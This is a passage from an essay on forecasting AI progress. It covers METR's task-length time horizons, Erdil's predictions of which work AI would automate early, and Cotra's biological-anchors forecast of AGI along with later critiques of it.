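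METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵏ*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls with length. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with a day's work. Nor does it mean that the model works for 12 hours, as it may finish much sooner.

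| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which predates a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long. The value for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit.

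Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but this doesn't explain why the horizon doubles in four months rather than four years. To predict a date, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue, but the rate has already changed once. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for models since 2024.

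The horizon is a poor predictor of how well models write prose. GPT-4 could write a passable school essay in March 2023, when its horizon was 3.5 minutes. A person might take three hours to write one, about 50 times as long. A forecast based on the horizon would have predicted passable essays only when GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out.

Using the horizon to predict novels would be just as unreliable. If a novel takes a writer 2,000 hours, a horizon that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months would reach that length in the middle of 2028. But METR's tasks have answers that a program or a fixed set of rules can score, and nobody has such a test for novels. The hours also aren't comparable, because a programmer may spend most of 12 hours finding one fault, while a novelist may spend 12 hours improving a chapter that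 was already acceptable.

In the puzzles that Wang and colleagues gave to people and models, human time also predicted difficulty well for puzzles of the same kind, but not across different kinds. For the same reason, METR's results apply only to software and similar work, and a forecast about writing would need a set of timed and scored writing tasks.

### Erdil's list of early and late work

In December 2024 Erdil used his version of Moravec's evolutionary explanation to predict which work AI would automate first. For early automation he looked for weak evolutionary pressure, large differences in ability and plentiful data. His list of early work included:

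- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- much of what senior managers do, at least the parts that don't require them to be present

Erdil expected manual work, such as that of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, to take longer to automate. He didn't expect this of teachers and pharmacists, who also work in person, because he thinks their jobs don't demand complex perception or movement.

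The prediction about mathematics has done very well, judging by FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes proof. But some evidence for it was already public, because a week before Erdil's essay appeared, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model could solve about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems that existed then. Success in mathematics also doesn't show that all scientific reasoning is easy to automate, since research in other subjects also involves experiments and choosing what to study.

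Software has gone roughly as Erdil expected, if METR's horizons are a good guide. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. The best current models can probably do this already. METR's tasks are tidier than most real jobs, though, so the horizons don't show how much of a software engineer's work a model could take over.

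AI's progress on novels has lagged behind its progress on mathematics. Models write good passages, but there is little evidence that one can write a good novel without a person directing it. Erdil's reasoning implies that novels should have come first, because he wrote that they meet all his conditions, including plenty of data, while the lack of good data was the one obstacle for mathematics.

He probably underestimated the value of automatic checking. He did expect companies to get around the shortage of mathematical data by paying people to write some and having models generate more. But a generated solution is easy to check, unlike a generated novel, and this difference isn't reflected in a skill's evolutionary age or the spread in human ability.

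Driverless cars are a difficult case for the other half of the list. Driving depends heavily on perception, and Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, while models still can't write a good novel by themselves. But driving requires only simple movements, since a computer can control the steering and brakes directly, whereas a plumber has to reach behind a sink and loosen a corroded nut by feel. As Erdil predicted, no robot is known to do a plumber's or a mechanic's whole job, though less than two years have passed since the prediction.

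His success in forecasting manual work doesn't confirm the evolutionary explanation either. Robots have far less training data than language models, so manual work should be automated late whether evolution or data matters more. If robots still learned skilled movement slowly from a vast amount of data, that would be better evidence for evolution's role.

An earlier forecast shows how badly such lists can go wrong. In a newsletter published by Epoch AI, Erdil describes how Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that the spread of automation would depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. On that assumption, open-ended writing looks very hard, because nobody can list everything an essay might need to include. Frey and Osborne had judged how hard it would be to write a program by hand, but the networks that succeeded learned from text and didn't need such a list.

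Even people who agree on the order of tasks can disagree widely about dates. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all work that people can do remotely. Erdil contrasts this with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything in two or three years, and of economists such as William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than 100.

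### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, which she called *anchors*.

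One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOPs by a mid-range estimate. Another is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, on the theory that a machine might have to repeat evolution's whole search. This comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOPs, nearly all performed by nematode worms because they are so numerous.

The more plausible anchors lie between these two. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a network about as powerful as a brain. The result depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. Suppose it uses 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and needs a trillion examples, a number chosen only for illustration. Training takes 10²⁷ FLOPs if each example lasts one second, 6 × 10³² if each lasts a week, and about 3 × 10³⁴ if each lasts a year.

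Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. She then estimated the growth of *effective compute*, the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently training methods use it. In her model, AGI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches that requirement, and her central forecast for that date was in the 2050s.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He argues that Cotra was right about a great deal, including that AI would improve mainly through more computation. But he thinks her date was about 20 years too late, mostly because she underestimated progress in training methods. She had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. According to Epoch's data, it improved by 200% a year, so each year the same result took a third of the computation.

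Together with smaller errors, this raised the growth in effective compute from an expected 3.6-fold a year to 10.7-fold. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified calculation with constant growth, starting from GPT-3 in 2020:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years if AGI needs 10¹² times GPT-3's training | Years if it needs 10¹⁵ times |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as expected | 22 | 27 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only the efficiency error | 13 | 16 |
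| 10.7-fold, as measured | 12 | 15 |

Assuming AGI is a thousand times harder to train delays its forecast arrival by only three to five years, while using the measured growth rate brings it forward by 10 to 12. The estimate of difficulty therefore mattered less than the estimate of growth. Alexander similarly argues that the date barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network that has to learn tasks lasting hours to days.

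However, Cotra's growth estimate also included a judgment of difficulty. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can't directly measure how close they are to it and might have to solve several problems at once. But later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, because people have already made most of the easy improvements on easier tasks. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent little time on this part of the model.

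The forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as most forecasters now expect. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn's earlier objection that the model used single values for quantities such as the efficiency of training methods, when it should have used ranges that could change over time.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach. According to Alexander, he didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to invent some new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody in 1900 could have worked out when people would build an aeroplane from how much energy a bird uses. He also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s even if current methods would take that long, because people would probably find better ones first.

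Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was basically right about the date but that the new method hasn't appeared. The main change since 2020 has been to let models compute for longer before they answer, which Alexander considers too small to count. One reader disagreed, saying this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The reader argued that GPT-5 seems to have improved greatly on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the training computation, whereas earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Another reader defended Cotra, arguing that longer computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so this gain can't continue for long.

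One critic argued that the evolution anchor's estimate of how hard it is to produce human intelligence consists almost entirely of computation done by worms, so the method that produced it no longer addresses the question. On this view, offsetting an anchor that is far too high with one that is far too low doesn't solve the problem, because the same method produced the anchors in the middle. The criticism seems right about the evolution anchor, but the middle anchors have some independent support from estimates of the brain's computation.

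A reader named David Schneider-Joseph had a more specific objection, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the learning methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same answer. An estimate of the *remaining* difficulty should change as methods improve. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

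None of these people can settle the argument yet, because they are mostly comparing Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts, not with the arrival of AGI. When John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into an updated version of her model, it gave a date of 2030. Many people in the field now expect a date close to that, but they and the model could both be wrong.

It is also close to the forecast that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. He estimated the brain's computation at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. If he turns out to be right, it will be partly luck, because much of the progress in AI since then has come from companies spending more on computers and finding better ways to train networks.
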